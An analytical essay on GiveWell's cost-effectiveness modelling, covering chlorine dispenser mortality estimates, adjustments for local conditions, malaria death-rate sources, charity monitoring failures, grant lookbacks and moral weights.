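Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present proposed a different method in their entry to GiveWell's contest for critics. They treated the trials and the indirect calculation as two uncertain estimates of the same quantity and combined them in a weighted average. A GiveWell staff member had tried the same kind of average for deworming, using a prior where Romer and Romer Present used the indirect estimate.

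The main difference is in the share of deaths that clean water could affect. GiveWell's cap fixes this share at 68.6%. Romer and Romer Present treated 68.6% as close to the top of a range centred on 42%, with 95% of the probability between 21% and 67%.

Witold Więcek, the statistician who helped to write the meta-analysis and later questioned the evidence on vitamin A, examined how this affected the Kenyan result. Więcek (2023), in *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest and water quality interventions*, gives the trial estimate as about 8% and the indirect one as 3.5%. The trial estimate is higher than GiveWell's 6.1% largely because the two critics put the excluded Kenyan trial back. A simple average would be 5.75%, but their model treated the indirect estimate as much more precise and gave it three quarters of the weight, so the combined figure was 4.6%. They started with a higher trial estimate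 than GiveWell but still ended up about a fifth lower. With their other changes, the estimated cost-effectiveness of the dispensers fell by 23%, while that of in-line chlorination barely changed.

Więcek thought averaging was a clear improvement on a cap, which discards information in two ways. Once the trial estimate is above the cap, its size stops mattering, so estimates of 6.1% and 20% give the same result. When the trial estimate is below the cap, the indirect evidence has no effect, however far it is from the trial estimate. An average always uses both estimates and accounts for how uncertain each one is.

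He was less convinced by the 4.6% itself, because it depended heavily on how confident the two critics were about the share of deaths. When he kept their central value of 42% but doubled the spread around it, the estimate rose to 5.5%, almost the same as GiveWell's. When he treated the 68.6% as a confident best guess instead of an upper limit, the estimate rose to 6.8%. He offered these figures only as illustrations and admitted he might be biased against the indirect method because he knew the trials so much better.

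The method also assumes the two estimates are independent, and they aren't. The trials that recorded deaths also measured diarrhoea, so if chance made a trial's result look better on one measure, it may well have done the same on the other. Counting the two estimates as separate evidence makes the combined estimate look more certain than it is. When Więcek assumed a strong correlation of 0.75 between the two effects, the result rose from 4.6% to just above 5%.

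The choice of method therefore changes the Kenyan figure by about one percentage point, less than the uncertainty in either source. With averaging, as with a written prior, a critic such as Więcek can change one input and rerun the calculation. Even when a cap gives a similar number, readers can't tell from the cap how much confidence to place in that number.

### What has changed since 2022

GiveWell has since revised most of the inputs. Its *Lookback* of September 2025 lists the changes and reviews a grant of up to $64.7 million that GiveWell recommended for the dispensers in January 2022.

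| Input | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in child deaths, five pooled trials | 14% | 12% |
| Deduction for doubt about that result | 20% | 25% |
| Fall in diarrhoea used for the cap | 19% | 26% |
| Cap for Kenya | 5.6% | 10.8% |
| Cap for Uganda | 8.4% | 11.2% |
| Cap for Malawi | 10.9% | 11.8% |

The pooled effect fell because GiveWell removed one of the comparison groups in a large Kenyan trial. That group had received no home visits, while families in the other groups had received frequent visits, which might have saved lives by themselves.

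The caps rose mainly because a newer review of the diarrhoea trials found a larger benefit and because GiveWell revised its estimates of how many people use chlorine. In Kenya, the highest effect that GiveWell considers plausible has almost doubled in three years. The old cap was another uncertain estimate and can't have been much of a limit on what was biologically possible, yet GiveWell used it to override the trial results.

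GiveWell's best guess is now that the dispensers reduced child deaths by about 6% across the three countries, well below all three caps. This figure therefore comes almost entirely from the trials and the local adjustments. The indirect evidence, which decided the Kenyan result in 2022, has little or no effect on it. Cohen, a GiveWell researcher, has said that the cap is usually higher than the initial best guess and does not change the result. In his example for in-line chlorination, a 25% fall in diarrhoea and a 70% share of deaths produce a cap of about 17%, but he says that GiveWell does not have much confidence in the assumptions behind it.

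GiveWell's staff think there is a 50% chance that the true effect of the dispensers on deaths is between 3% and 10%. Over that range, the value of the grant would vary from about 4x to 6x, with a best guess of 5x. The multiple varies less than the effect on deaths partly because the model also counts lower medical bills and higher income in later life, which made up about half of the estimated benefits in Kenya in 2022. GiveWell originally rated the grant at 7x. Most of the drop to 5x comes from new evidence that fewer people were using the dispensers.

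The best way to measure the effect on deaths would be a trial large enough to detect it. GiveWell has been trying to set one up since January 2023, when it began funding preparatory work at the University of Chicago. It spent about $2.7 million on that work and expected to fund the full trial by spring 2024, but the researchers never produced a proposal. The main problem was that the gap in chlorine use between treated and control households was smaller than they had expected. Halving that gap roughly halves the effect on deaths, so a trial needs about four times as many children to detect it.

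In May 2025 GiveWell tried again with a $2.1 million grant to another team. GiveWell's *University of California, Berkeley*, the page on that grant, describes a pilot in 40 communities in the Nigerian states of Kano and Cross River. Twenty randomly chosen communities receive in-line devices, and the researchers measure how much chlorine reaches people's water over a year. Because these devices need no effort from households, GiveWell hopes for a larger gap in chlorine use between the two groups than the earlier team found. The pilot is far too small to measure effects on deaths. Interim results were due in mid-to-late 2026 and a draft proposal for the full trial by January 2027.

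Such a trial would mean leaving some communities without chlorine for a year or more, in places where many children die. GiveWell thinks the concern is partly answered because no other large programme would have treated their water. In 2025 it gave a 60% chance that this work would lead it to fund a mortality trial by November 2027. The trial would still have to follow tens of thousands of children before its result could replace the 12%.

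## Carrying a trial result to another place

A trial result can be perfectly true and still describe only the people who took part. GiveWell spends its money on other people, usually somewhere else and often decades later. It allows for the difference with an external validity adjustment, a second multiplier that follows the discount for doubt:

effect where the charity works = discounted trial effect × external validity adjustment

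This multiplier can be above 1, because a programme may work better in its new setting than it did in the trial.

In *Understanding the gaps between academia and policymaking*, a talk he gave as a senior fellow at GiveWell, Brown explains how researchers there decide how much to mark down a trial result when applying it elsewhere. They write out each step by which the programme should produce its benefit, then ask what local conditions could make that step fail. For mosquito nets, the insecticide has to kill the local mosquitoes as well as it did in the trials, and malaria has to kill enough children for prevention to matter. Households also have to use the nets about as much as they did in the trials, and the nets have to be of similar quality. If all the steps should work the same way, Brown would not mark down a foreign study much. He also warns against treating a study as relevant just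 because it comes from the right country.

His main example is Fortify Health, a charity that helps Indian millers add iron to wheat flour to reduce anaemia. The evidence was a meta-analysis of 18 trials, in which the average participant ate an extra 1,903 milligrams of iron a year. GiveWell expected Fortify Health's customers to eat 67% as much. But the benefit depends on how much iron the body absorbs, and Fortify Health uses a compound that people absorb about 2.3 times as well as ferrous sulphate, one of the compounds in the trials. After correcting for the compounds, GiveWell estimated that the customers would absorb 167% as much iron as the trial participants, despite eating less.

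Tea drinking and initial iron levels might also matter, because tea reduces iron absorption and people who start with less iron may absorb more of it. GiveWell had no data on what the customers drank or on their iron levels, so it did not adjust for either.

GiveWell took 5% off its estimate of the value of GiveDirectly's cash transfers to allow for possible harm to people in neighbouring villages. The figure was a judgment call. When a charity gives money to one village, prices may rise in the next one and leave people there worse off. How much they rise depends on how easily traders can move goods between markets, and the total harm depends on how many households live nearby. GiveDirectly did not record where those households were, and studies conflicted on whether the effect on neighbours was good, bad or zero. GiveWell gave little weight to a study from the Philippines, where the markets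 were on different islands.

### Why a percentage travels better than a count

GiveWell usually carries over the percentage by which a programme reduced deaths in a trial, not the number of deaths it averted. Suppose malaria kills 10 in every 1,000 young children a year in the trial area, and bed nets cut this to 5. In a second area, malaria kills only 4 in 1,000. Applying the same percentage there gives 2 deaths averted per 1,000, while applying the same number gives 5, which is more than the total that occur. There is also a physical reason to expect a similar percentage, because a net stops some share of the infectious bites a child would otherwise get.

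The percentage reduction in deaths has to be applied to the right total, either malaria deaths or deaths from all causes. If malaria causes half of all child deaths in the trial area, nets that halve malaria deaths reduce all child deaths by 25%. Where malaria causes a tenth of child deaths, the same nets reduce the total by only 5%. The older Ugandan model therefore corrected its all-cause figure for malaria's share of deaths.

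Even a program's percentage effect can differ from place to place. Where mosquitoes infect children many times a year, stopping half the bites may still leave most children infected. Vitamin A supplements mainly help children who lack the vitamin, and about 60% of children in the trials lacked it. New evidence led GiveWell to lower its estimate of deficiency in Nigeria from 21.6% to 13.5%, according to its *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (December 2025). If only deficient children benefited, that revision alone would reduce the expected effect by more than a third.

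### Noisy tests and small numbers

A local measurement improves the estimate only if it reflects a real local difference. In its 2023 paper on uncertainty, GiveWell gave two examples where it had probably been adjusting its estimates in response to noise.

To estimate insecticide resistance, GiveWell used tests in which researchers expose mosquitoes to insecticide and count how many die. In many countries, the share that died ranged from 0% to 100% across tests. GiveWell averaged all the tests in each country and made no further correction. It then reduced its estimate of nets' effectiveness by 59% in Chad and by 14% in Nigeria, which share a border. A net in Nigeria therefore counted as about 2.1 times as effective as the same net in Chad (86 ÷ 41). Resistance doesn't change that much at a border, and GiveWell concluded that it might have been directing money away from Chad because of unreliable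 data.

One remedy is to move each country's figure towards the regional average. If GiveWell moved both figures halfway towards their midpoint, the reductions would be about 48% and 25%, and the Nigerian net would count as 1.4 times as effective. How far to move them depends on how much of the difference GiveWell judges to be noise. GiveWell also considered using a published statistical model that estimates resistance across the region and uses data from one side of a border to inform estimates on the other.

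The second example concerns the rotavirus vaccine, which prevents one cause of diarrhoea. To estimate how many diarrhoea deaths it could prevent, GiveWell divided deaths from rotavirus by deaths from diarrhoea in each area where it supported vaccination:

| | Bihar, India | Bauchi, Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from diarrhoea, under five | 11,546 | 10,839 |
| Of which from rotavirus | 195 | 3,857 |
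| Share the vaccine could prevent | 2% | 36% |

If Bihar had Bauchi's share, a perfect vaccine would prevent about 4,100 deaths there instead of 195. GiveWell thought the Indian figure implausible, since India gives the vaccine routinely and a trial there had found that it protects infants. GiveWell had taken Global Burden of Disease estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) and narrowed them by age, region and type of infection, and each restriction leaves less data to support the estimate.

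The mistake barely affected the result for vaccination, because rotavirus is one of many diseases the programmes prevent. The error in the resistance figure had a larger effect, because that figure multiplied the whole benefit of a net.

### Counting deaths from malaria

For a long time, GiveWell relied only on IHME for the death rate in the target area. In 2023 it searched its own work for errors, an exercise it calls red teaming. It concluded in *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* that it had taken these data "too much at face value".

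Malaria deaths are hard to count. Bluewin's *Malaria vaccinations reduced child mortality* (2026) describes a large study of the malaria vaccine in 158 areas of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi. The researchers explain that many children die at home before anyone diagnoses them, and that even in hospital, doctors often can't tell whether malaria killed a child or the child merely had it. They therefore counted deaths from every cause except injury, which required more than 26,000 local reporters. They found 13% fewer deaths in the areas that offered the vaccine.

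In most African countries, the evidence comes from verbal autopsies, in which researchers ask relatives about a dead child's symptoms and infer the cause. An old Center for Global Development commentary, *Malaria Estimate Sausages by WHO and IHME*, noted that an estimate for all of Nigeria was based mainly on one study of 227 malaria deaths in a Nigerian village.

IHME and a United Nations group, the Inter-agency Group for Child Mortality Estimation, use such studies to build statistical models, and fill the gaps with data from countries that look similar. For Chad, IHME estimated that 0.69% of children die of malaria before they turn five, while the UN group's figure was about 1.6%. But Cohen (2024) reported in *Research I'd like to see* that the two sources nearly agree on Guinea and that the UN figure for Uganda is about 45% of IHME's. Because the difference varies in size and direction,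 GiveWell can't fix the problem by raising every IHME figure by the same amount.

GiveWell now averages several sources to estimate child mortality. Its *Guidance on Burden* (2025) recommends giving similar weight to IHME, the UN group and good recent household surveys, which ask mothers to list every child they have had and when any of them died. It recommends less weight for small surveys and for the counts that clinics report to governments. For Burkina Faso, GiveWell also included the control groups of recent trials, and estimated 9.4 deaths from all causes per 1,000 children aged 1–59 months each year. Death rates from control groups need some caution because children in a trial may get better care than their neighbours.

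GiveWell also has to avoid correcting for the same disagreement twice. Suppose the UN group reports 20% more child deaths than IHME but attributes the same share of them to malaria. Its count of malaria deaths will also be 20% higher. If GiveWell raised IHME's total deaths by 20% and then raised malaria deaths by another 20%, its estimate of malaria deaths would be 44% above IHME's. It therefore compares total deaths and the share from each disease separately.

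The guidance shows how the new method worked for two places that GiveWell considered for nets. Each percentage applies to the running total above it:

| Yearly malaria deaths, ages 1–59 months | Chad | Nigeria (selected states) |
|---|---|---|
| IHME national estimate | 0.15% | 0.32% |
| Other sources | +72% | +14% |
| Target area compared with the country | +20% | 0% |
| Deaths malaria contributed to indirectly | +77% | +64% |
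| Effect of malaria medicine | −9% | −10% |
| Effect of vaccines | −3% | −13% |
| Deaths that existing nets prevent | +42% | +47% |
| Death rate if nobody had nets | 0.69% | 0.69% |

IHME's figure for Nigeria was about twice its figure for Chad, yet the final estimates are equal. The second row accounts for much of the change. Without that row, Chad's rate would be about 0.40%, and a net there would appear to save about 40% fewer lives.

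GiveWell directed $3.3 million for seasonal malaria medicine and $25.9 million for nets to Chad, which it probably would not have done without the higher estimate. In June 2025 it added $10.4 million to extend the medicine to 31 more districts, again citing the high burden of malaria (GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — SMC Expansion in Chad (June 2025)*).

GiveWell decided not to renew a $20 million net campaign in the Nigerian state of Anambra after finding that it had overestimated the burden there. In Cameroon, a new mortality estimate raised a vitamin A programme above GiveWell's threshold, and GiveWell renewed about $5 million for it. After allowing for decisions it might have reached anyway, GiveWell credits the change with $34 million in grants made and $14 million declined, out of about $340 million in 2024.

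The widest gap was in maternal deaths in Nigeria. The UN estimated 1,047 per 100,000 live births, about 3.5 times IHME's estimate of 299. In a later report, GiveWell describes the gap as "roughly 3x". GiveWell doesn't know why the estimates differ. It plans to average these sources too, and has begun to look at programmes for mothers that it might have dismissed based on IHME's numbers.

Averaging the two sources keeps GiveWell from relying entirely on the worse one, but it doesn't show which one that is. GiveWell believes there are no recent verbal autopsies in Chad, so both estimates depend at least partly on deaths in other countries. The 70% increase is roughly what a simple average of the two would produce, and the $29 million depends on it. In Uganda, by contrast, giving the two sources equal weight would lower the death rate in GiveWell's simplified net model by about 28% and the cost-effectiveness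 estimate from 15.5x to about 11x.

GiveWell therefore also checks whether the final numbers make sense. Its model once put the malaria death rate without nets at 0.67% in Lagos, Nigeria's largest city, and 0.19% in Borno in the north-east. This surprised the researchers because malaria is usually described as worse in the north. They had deducted too much for the malaria medicine that children in Borno already receive, since IHME's figures partly reflect it. In Lagos, the model implied that malaria caused nearly all child deaths. IHME attributed about half of them directly to malaria, and GiveWell added 75% for indirect deaths, as it had in Uganda. With that addition, malaria deaths would exceed total deaths anywhere malaria directly caused more than 57% of them. GiveWell now adds less where malaria's direct share is high. The revised rate is higher in Borno (0.52%) than in Lagos (0.36%).

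GiveWell was right to fix those errors. But it looked for them because the answer was surprising, and it might have accepted an equally wrong answer that matched its expectations. Better data would reduce the need for this kind of check. In Burkina Faso, an American-funded project trained health workers and set up checks on malaria records, and the data clearly became more accurate between 2014 and 2017, according to Rethink Priorities' *Data systems for malaria*.

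In autumn 2026 GiveWell announced a podcast episode in which a researcher describes a project to better estimate how many children die of malaria. The timing matters because GiveWell aims to grant at least $2.5 billion in new malaria funding from 2027 through 2032.

### When the drug itself may not work

GiveWell's main worry about seasonal malaria medicine outside West Africa is that the treatment may no longer work there, a problem that a better count of deaths wouldn't solve. The strong evidence comes from West Africa, including the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Children there usually receive two drugs together, sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine (SP) and amodiaquine. In eastern and southern Africa, many malaria parasites carry mutations that make SP less likely to work.

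Trials of SP and amodiaquine in Uganda and Mozambique still found fairly strong protection. John Macke, a senior researcher, explained on GiveWell's podcast in January 2026 why these results aren't conclusive. At least one of the trials lost touch with some participants, which may have biased its result. Neither trial tested SP alone, so amodiaquine may be providing all the protection. If so, children would still benefit for now, but parasites that have to overcome only one effective drug can develop resistance faster. Many countries keep amodiaquine in reserve for treating malaria, and resistance could make it ineffective.

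GiveWell pays for the medicine in parts of Uganda and Mozambique, and its spreadsheet includes deductions for resistance and for the weaknesses of the trials. Macke said that taking those numbers literally would probably justify expanding to more places. GiveWell is holding back because it doesn't trust the deductions enough. This seems sensible, because a wrong death rate makes the estimated benefit too large or too small, but a programme that relies on SP could do nothing if the drug has stopped working.

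Genetic tests can indicate resistance to a drug, but they can't measure how much protection the drug still gives. GiveWell is supporting a trial to measure this, called CHAMP, in about 7,000 children under five in Malawi. It will compare SP, amodiaquine and chloroquine, alone and in combination. Chloroquine lost its effect 20 or 30 years ago, but there are signs that resistance to it has since faded. Countries no longer use it as a treatment, so resistance to it would do less harm.

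CHAMP has to be large because SP is so cheap and easy to give that even a weak effect could make it worth using. Two recent large trials of preventive treatment in East Africa could not rule out either no effect or a 30% reduction in malaria. CHAMP should be able to detect a reduction of 15% to 20%, which is about the smallest that GiveWell thinks would be cost-effective.

CHAMP will also test the assumption, which GiveWell makes for nets too, that halving infections halves deaths. This assumption would be wrong if the infections that still occur tend to be the severe ones. CHAMP is too small to measure deaths reliably, but it can show whether hospital admissions for malaria fall by about as much as infections do.

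GiveWell expects the first results in mid-to-late 2027 and thinks they could open up more than $100 million a year in cost-effective grants across eastern and southern Africa. It would still have to judge how far a result from Malawi applies in countries where resistance is more or less common.

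## Monitoring data and what charities deliver

Once GiveWell has discounted a trial result and adjusted it for the place, it has an estimate of what a programme does for one person. To turn this into a value per dollar, it needs to know how many people the charity reaches who would otherwise have gone without. Most of that information comes from the charity's own records. For a product such as a net, the calculation is roughly:

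added years of protection per dollar = (1 ÷ cost per item) × share of items used × people per item × years of protection × share of people who would otherwise have gone without

GiveWell calls the things a charity can count, such as nets delivered, "outputs", and the lives saved "outcomes". It puts the average cost of an output at $2 for a year of vitamin A supplements, $6 for a net, $7 for a course of malaria medicine and $146 for a vaccinated infant. These figures aren't comparable, because GiveWell counts every net delivered but only those infants who would have missed their vaccines without the programme.

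A low cost per output does not guarantee a low cost per life saved. For vitamin A funding from December 2024, GiveWell's spreadsheet of past grants lists a cost of $1.40 per additional person reached in Niger and $2.91 in the Nigerian state of Adamawa, about twice as much. The cost per life saved was about $950 in Niger and $9,600 in Adamawa, about ten times as much.

### From a purchased net to years of protection

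The table below follows 1,000 nets through the model. It combines figures from several countries, so it illustrates the method and doesn't describe any real campaign.

| Step | Figure | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Nets bought | | 1,000 nets |
| Nets that reach households | 97% (Zambia, 2023) | 970 nets |
| Nets that households use | 63% (Uganda model) | about 610 nets |
| People under each net | 1.8 (Uganda model) | 1,100 people |
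| Years of effective protection | 2.0 (Uganda model) | 2,200 person-years |
| People who would otherwise not use a net | 72% (Chad, 2024) | about 1,600 person-years |

At $6 a net, each added year of protection costs a little under $4. If 17% of the people are under five, as in Uganda, only about 270 of the 1,600 years of protection go to young children, who are the most likely to die of malaria.

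The 97% comes from records kept by the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF). AMF's records for an earlier Zambian campaign, in 2018, were poor. AMF blamed its data systems, not the distribution, and GiveWell found this explanation "reasonably credible". In the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), GiveWell worries that nets go missing unrecorded. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — Support for ITN Campaigns in DRC* (2025) cites bad roads, corruption and the difficulty of monitoring the last stage of delivery.

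After delivery, some families throw nets away, give them to others or use them for something else. The nets that remain develop holes and lose insecticide. GiveWell (2021) also notes that some people leave gaps around the net and some mosquitoes bite before bedtime. Some of this happened in the trials too, so GiveWell corrects only for differences from the trials.

The nets that charities deliver can also differ from those used in the trials. Many newer nets contain piperonyl butoxide (PBO), a chemical that makes the insecticide work better against resistant mosquitoes. GiveWell used to assume that chemicals faded from campaign nets about as fast as from the trial nets. It now reduces the effect of PBO nets by 20% in the second year and 40% in the third, which lowered the cost-effectiveness of its net programmes by 1% to 10%. A separate review of durability, which covered more brands and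 estimated how well torn nets still keep mosquitoes out, changed the results by between −5% and +12%.

### Children who would have had a net anyway

The Uganda model assumed that without a campaign only about 5% to 10% of people would have nets, as in the trials. But most of those trials took place in the 1980s and 1990s.

Clinics now give out nets at antenatal and vaccination visits, and some families get nets in other ways. When GiveWell examined survey data and spoke to people who work on malaria, it estimated how many children under five would use a net without a campaign:

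| Country | Share of young children |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | 23% |
| DRC | 28% |
| Chad | 28% |
| Zambia | 29% |

The change lowered the cost-effectiveness of net campaigns by about 20% to 25%. If the share of children who would have a net without a campaign rises from about 7% to 28%, the share who can benefit falls from about 93% to 72%, a relative drop of 23%, which is consistent with that estimate.

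The old figure of 5% to 10% was the share of people who had access to a net, while the new figures are the share of children who would use one. Since some people with a net don't sleep under it, the like-for-like increase is probably larger than it looks.

No grant decision changed as a result. With a threshold of 8x, a 25% cut changes a decision only if the campaign previously scored between 8x and about 10.7x. The locations in the December 2024 net grant still scored between 9x and 19x with the new figures. The lowest-scoring location would have scored 11x or 12x under the old assumption, and another error of the same size would have put it below the threshold.

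The estimate is hard to improve because campaigns and clinics share nets. In the DRC, clinics receive leftover campaign nets and later replace them for the next campaign. AMF told GiveWell that this saves on transport, and that clinics always need more nets than they have. This makes it difficult to say how many nets the clinics would hand out if the campaigns ended.

In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million towards 92 million nets for the DRC. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* estimates that half of these nets, 46 million, would not be distributed without the grant, and that the grant will avert about 67,000 deaths. That half is a share of nets distributed, not of children who would sleep under one, so it is not an update of the 28%.

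For vaccination, the same kind of check raised the estimate. GiveWell had assumed that the number of unvaccinated infants in northern Nigeria would fall by 5% a year without New Incentives' cash payments. Surveys from 2013 to 2023 suggested a fall of only 2% a year. At that rate, more infants would go unvaccinated without the payments than GiveWell had assumed, so the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness rose by 8% to 20%, depending on the state.

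### How a charity's own figures go wrong

The chlorine dispensers described earlier are the clearest case. Evidence Action installed about 24,000 new dispensers with GiveWell's 2022 grant, as planned. By the end of 2023 it was maintaining about 53,000 in total, slightly more than the 51,000 projected. But far fewer people were putting chlorine in their water than Evidence Action's monitoring indicated.

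GiveWell found this out partly by luck, because a separate study it had paid for in Kenya covered some of the same areas and found much less chlorine in people's water. The comparison was imperfect, since the villages only partly overlapped, the methods differed and some of the data was collected during the Covid-19 pandemic. The result was still worrying enough for Evidence Action to run a special check in Kenya. GiveWell then granted about $926,000 in March and April 2025 for household surveys in Uganda and Malawi by two outside research groups, the Development Innovation Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action.

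The outside surveyors followed Evidence Action's written instructions in the same places as its own staff, but worked separately. This was a good design because a large gap between the two sets of results would point to how staff had carried out the instructions rather than the instructions themselves. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), the transcript of a June webinar, programme director Julie Faller said that how staff had carried out the instructions explained most of the gap. Staff had probably departed from the rules for choosing households and for reading the chlorine tests. There were three or four such biases, and they multiplied; four errors that each inflated a figure by 32% would be enough to triple it.

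GiveWell had expected about half of the people near a dispenser to use it, but now thinks the share was roughly a sixth, according to Elie Hassenfeld, its chief executive. Other things being equal, a third as many users would mean a third of the benefit, reducing the original 7x to a little over 2x. GiveWell decided not to renew the grant. Evidence Action's *Following the Evidence Even When It's Hard* says the charity will leave Malawi entirely and shrink the Ugandan programme to 55% of its current reach, after phasing out about 56% of its Kenyan dispensers the year before.

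GiveWell commissioned the outside surveys more than three years after making the original grant. They cost about 1.4% as much as the grant, and even a less costly monitoring error than this one would have justified the expense.

Self-reports may overstate net use. In most of the AMF surveys that GiveWell (2021) relied on, respondents reported that 75% to 90% of people in the targeted households slept under a net. Some may have given the answer they thought the surveyor wanted. GiveWell suspects that participants in net durability studies also overstate their use because they know researchers are watching, and it expects correcting for this to lower cost-effectiveness by up to 10%.

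GiveWell worried that the people who collected data for Helen Keller Intl's vitamin A surveys might have had reasons to report high coverage. In February 2024 the charity agreed to change its methods. Independent monitors now revisit 10% of the survey clusters, which are small areas sampled as a group, and list the households there. In its summary, GiveWell describes this as a check of "10% of households". GiveWell has not fully vetted the changes, and may also pay an outside evaluator to check the charity's data.

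The charity's costs had also looked implausibly low in four countries, so GiveWell had used an average across countries instead. After investigating, it concluded that the differences were probably real. For example, larger populations spread fixed costs over more children, and handing out vitamin A during an existing vaccination campaign costs less.

National household surveys offer another check, because the people who run them have no stake in the charity. GiveWell now uses them directly to estimate how many people use nets. For New Incentives, the 2023–24 national survey generally found smaller changes in vaccination than the charity's own surveys had. The charity's figures may be too high, but the national survey interviewed few people in each state, and New Incentives works in only part of each one, so a state average would dilute its effect. GiveWell looked more closely at the states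 with the largest gaps but did not materially change its decisions.

### Predictions compared with results

GiveWell usually waits two or three years before reviewing a grant in what it calls a lookback. It compares the expected cost and number of people reached with the actual figures, then updates the rest of the model with newer research. GiveWell published the first two lookbacks in July 2025.

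| Grant | Predicted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination incentives, Nigeria, 2020 ($17 million) | 4,000 deaths averted | 8,000 deaths averted |
| Vitamin A, Nigeria, 2021 ($7.5 million) | 24x | 3x to 11x, depending on the state |
| Iron in wheat flour, India, 2021 | not stated here as a multiple | about twice as cost-effective as predicted |
| Chlorine dispensers, 2022 (about $65 million) | 7x | 5x in 2025, before the outside surveys |
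| Nets, DRC, 2023 | child deaths down about 25% | child deaths down about 25% |
| Pneumonia treatment, Tanzania, 2016–2022 ($13 million) | more clinics with the drug | 90% of clinics stocked it, up from 48% |

New Incentives did better mainly because enrolling a child cost about $18 by 2024, instead of the predicted $39. The charity became more efficient and spread its fixed costs over more children. The Nigerian currency also lost value, so each donated dollar paid for more, but that isn't evidence of good forecasting or good management.

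The vitamin A programme is more troubling because the charity did roughly what it had promised. Helen Keller Intl reached close to the expected number of children in the first two years and spent about $5.5 million, against an expected $5 million. GiveWell nevertheless cut its estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness from 24 times that of cash to between 3 and 11 times (2 to 11 in a GiveWell blog post). Even in the best state, the new figure is less than half of the prediction. Perfect monitoring of delivery would not have revealed this drop, which had other causes. New Nigerian data had led GiveWell to lower its estimate of vitamin A deficiency, and more children were getting supplements through routine health services.

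In September 2025 GiveWell recommended a grant to help two Nigerian states and Côte d'Ivoire move from vitamin A campaigns to routine delivery. By contrast, it renewed its support for Fortify Health's flour programme with $10 million after finding that the charity's 2021 grant had done about twice as much good per dollar as projected.

The Tanzanian grants paid Results for Development, a non-profit, to advise the government on supplying amoxicillin, an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. GiveWell judged them about as cost-effective as it had predicted, but with less confidence, because the government already wanted to increase the supply. To estimate roughly what would have happened without the grants, GiveWell tracked medicines they did not cover. Stocks of those rose too, but more slowly.

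Of the six programmes, two did about twice as well as predicted, two did much worse and two came out close to the prediction. GiveWell reviews only some of its grants, so these proportions may not hold for the rest. The results still show that errors of a factor of two or more are common even in programmes GiveWell has studied for years. Cohen recalled that the New Incentives grant had been close to GiveWell's threshold, and said that turning it down would have been a mistake.

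### What delivery data leave to the trials

The figure of 8,000 deaths averted by New Incentives is still an estimate. The charity's records show how many infants enrolled and whether they kept to the vaccination schedule. To estimate deaths averted from those records, GiveWell relies on an older trial of the programme and on research into the vaccines. If the vaccines prevent fewer deaths than GiveWell assumes, the prediction and the lookback will both be too high, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

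Even the step from vaccination to immunity is uncertain. In a pilot study in Nigeria, researchers tested vaccinated infants' blood for signs of immunity, and the results were poor. An expert told GiveWell that the most likely cause was badly collected samples and unreliable test kits. GiveWell agrees, but can't rule out a problem with the vaccines.

Unlike the other lookbacks, the DRC lookback estimated the effect of net campaigns on deaths. Campaigns reached different provinces at different times, so researchers used national survey data to compare children born just before a campaign with children born just after it. They found that campaigns reduced the risk of death by about 25%. This is plausible, because GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026) estimates that malaria contributes to about 56% of deaths among children under five there. If nets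 reduce those deaths by 45%, the same percentage by which they reduced malaria cases in the trials, total deaths fall by about 25%.

The timing of the campaigns was not random. If other health services tended to improve in a province at about the same time, the estimated effect of the nets would include some of the benefit from those services. Still, this evidence comes from recent campaigns rather than from decades-old trials, which makes it a much stronger check than recalculating the model with new delivery figures. GiveWell is now looking for a similar way to detect whether vaccination incentives have reduced deaths in northern Nigeria.

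GiveWell also paid for interviews in the DRC, mainly in places where campaigns had had problems. People described fraud, favouritism by distributors and nets used to make log rafts. Hassenfeld said the problems were about as serious as GiveWell had already assumed in its model. The survey data pointed to a more regular problem, with few people still having a net to sleep under by the second or third year after a campaign. Campaigns usually take place every three years, and GiveWell is considering whether to pay for more frequent ones or for nets given out at antenatal visits.

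## Putting deaths averted and income on one scale

Trial results and delivery data together can show how many deaths a programme averts or how much it raises incomes, but not whether a programme that saves lives is better than one that relieves poverty. GiveWell (2025) gives the example of choosing between three results that cost the same: doubling the income of six very poor households for a year, correcting clubfoot in five children, or preventing one child's death from malaria. Choosing one means judging it to be worth more than the others. GiveWell makes that judgment explicit with moral weights, numbers that represent how much one outcome is worth relative to another.

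As in the Uganda net model, one unit of value is one person's consumption doubled for a year, where consumption means the goods and services a person uses. GiveWell counts proportional increases, because an extra dollar helps a poor person more than a richer one:

units of value = people × years × log₂(consumption after ÷ consumption before)

An extra $1,000 a year is worth one unit to someone who was living on $1,000, and about 0.58 units to someone who was living on $2,000. With about four people in each household, the cash in GiveWell's example is worth roughly 25 units. GiveWell values averting a lifetime of disability from clubfoot at 30 units, so treating five children is worth 150. Preventing the death of a child aged one to four is worth 127. By these weights, the clubfoot treatment ranks slightly above preventing the death, and the cash ranks far below both.

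### Where the weights come from

GiveWell set its current weights in 2020:

| Outcome | Units of value |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Averting a year of healthy life lost to disability | 2.3 |
| Averting a stillbirth a month before birth | 33 |
| Averting the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Averting a death at age 1–4 | 127 |
| Averting a death at age 5–9 | 134 |
| Averting a death at age 40 | 86 |
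| Averting a death over age 80 | 12 |

The 116 units in the Uganda net model are an average over the ages at which malaria kills children under five. For older people, the average is 73. Averting a newborn's death is worth about a third less than averting a toddler's. McGuire and colleagues criticised GiveWell for not tracking age at death closely enough in each country.

GiveWell (2020) combined three sources to compare deaths at different ages. It gave 60% of the weight to a survey of about 70 of its largest donors, 10% to one staff member whose views were close to the staff median, and 30% to years of life lost, a standard health measure that values a death by how long the person would otherwise have lived. GiveWell used this measure partly as a stand-in for a survey of poor people in Ghana and Kenya, because that survey's results by age were too erratic to use. For example, respondents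 seemed to value children of seven and eight far more than children of six or nine.

GiveWell relied most on the donors' answers because it found them the most plausible and because only the donors distinguished a newborn from a one-year-old.

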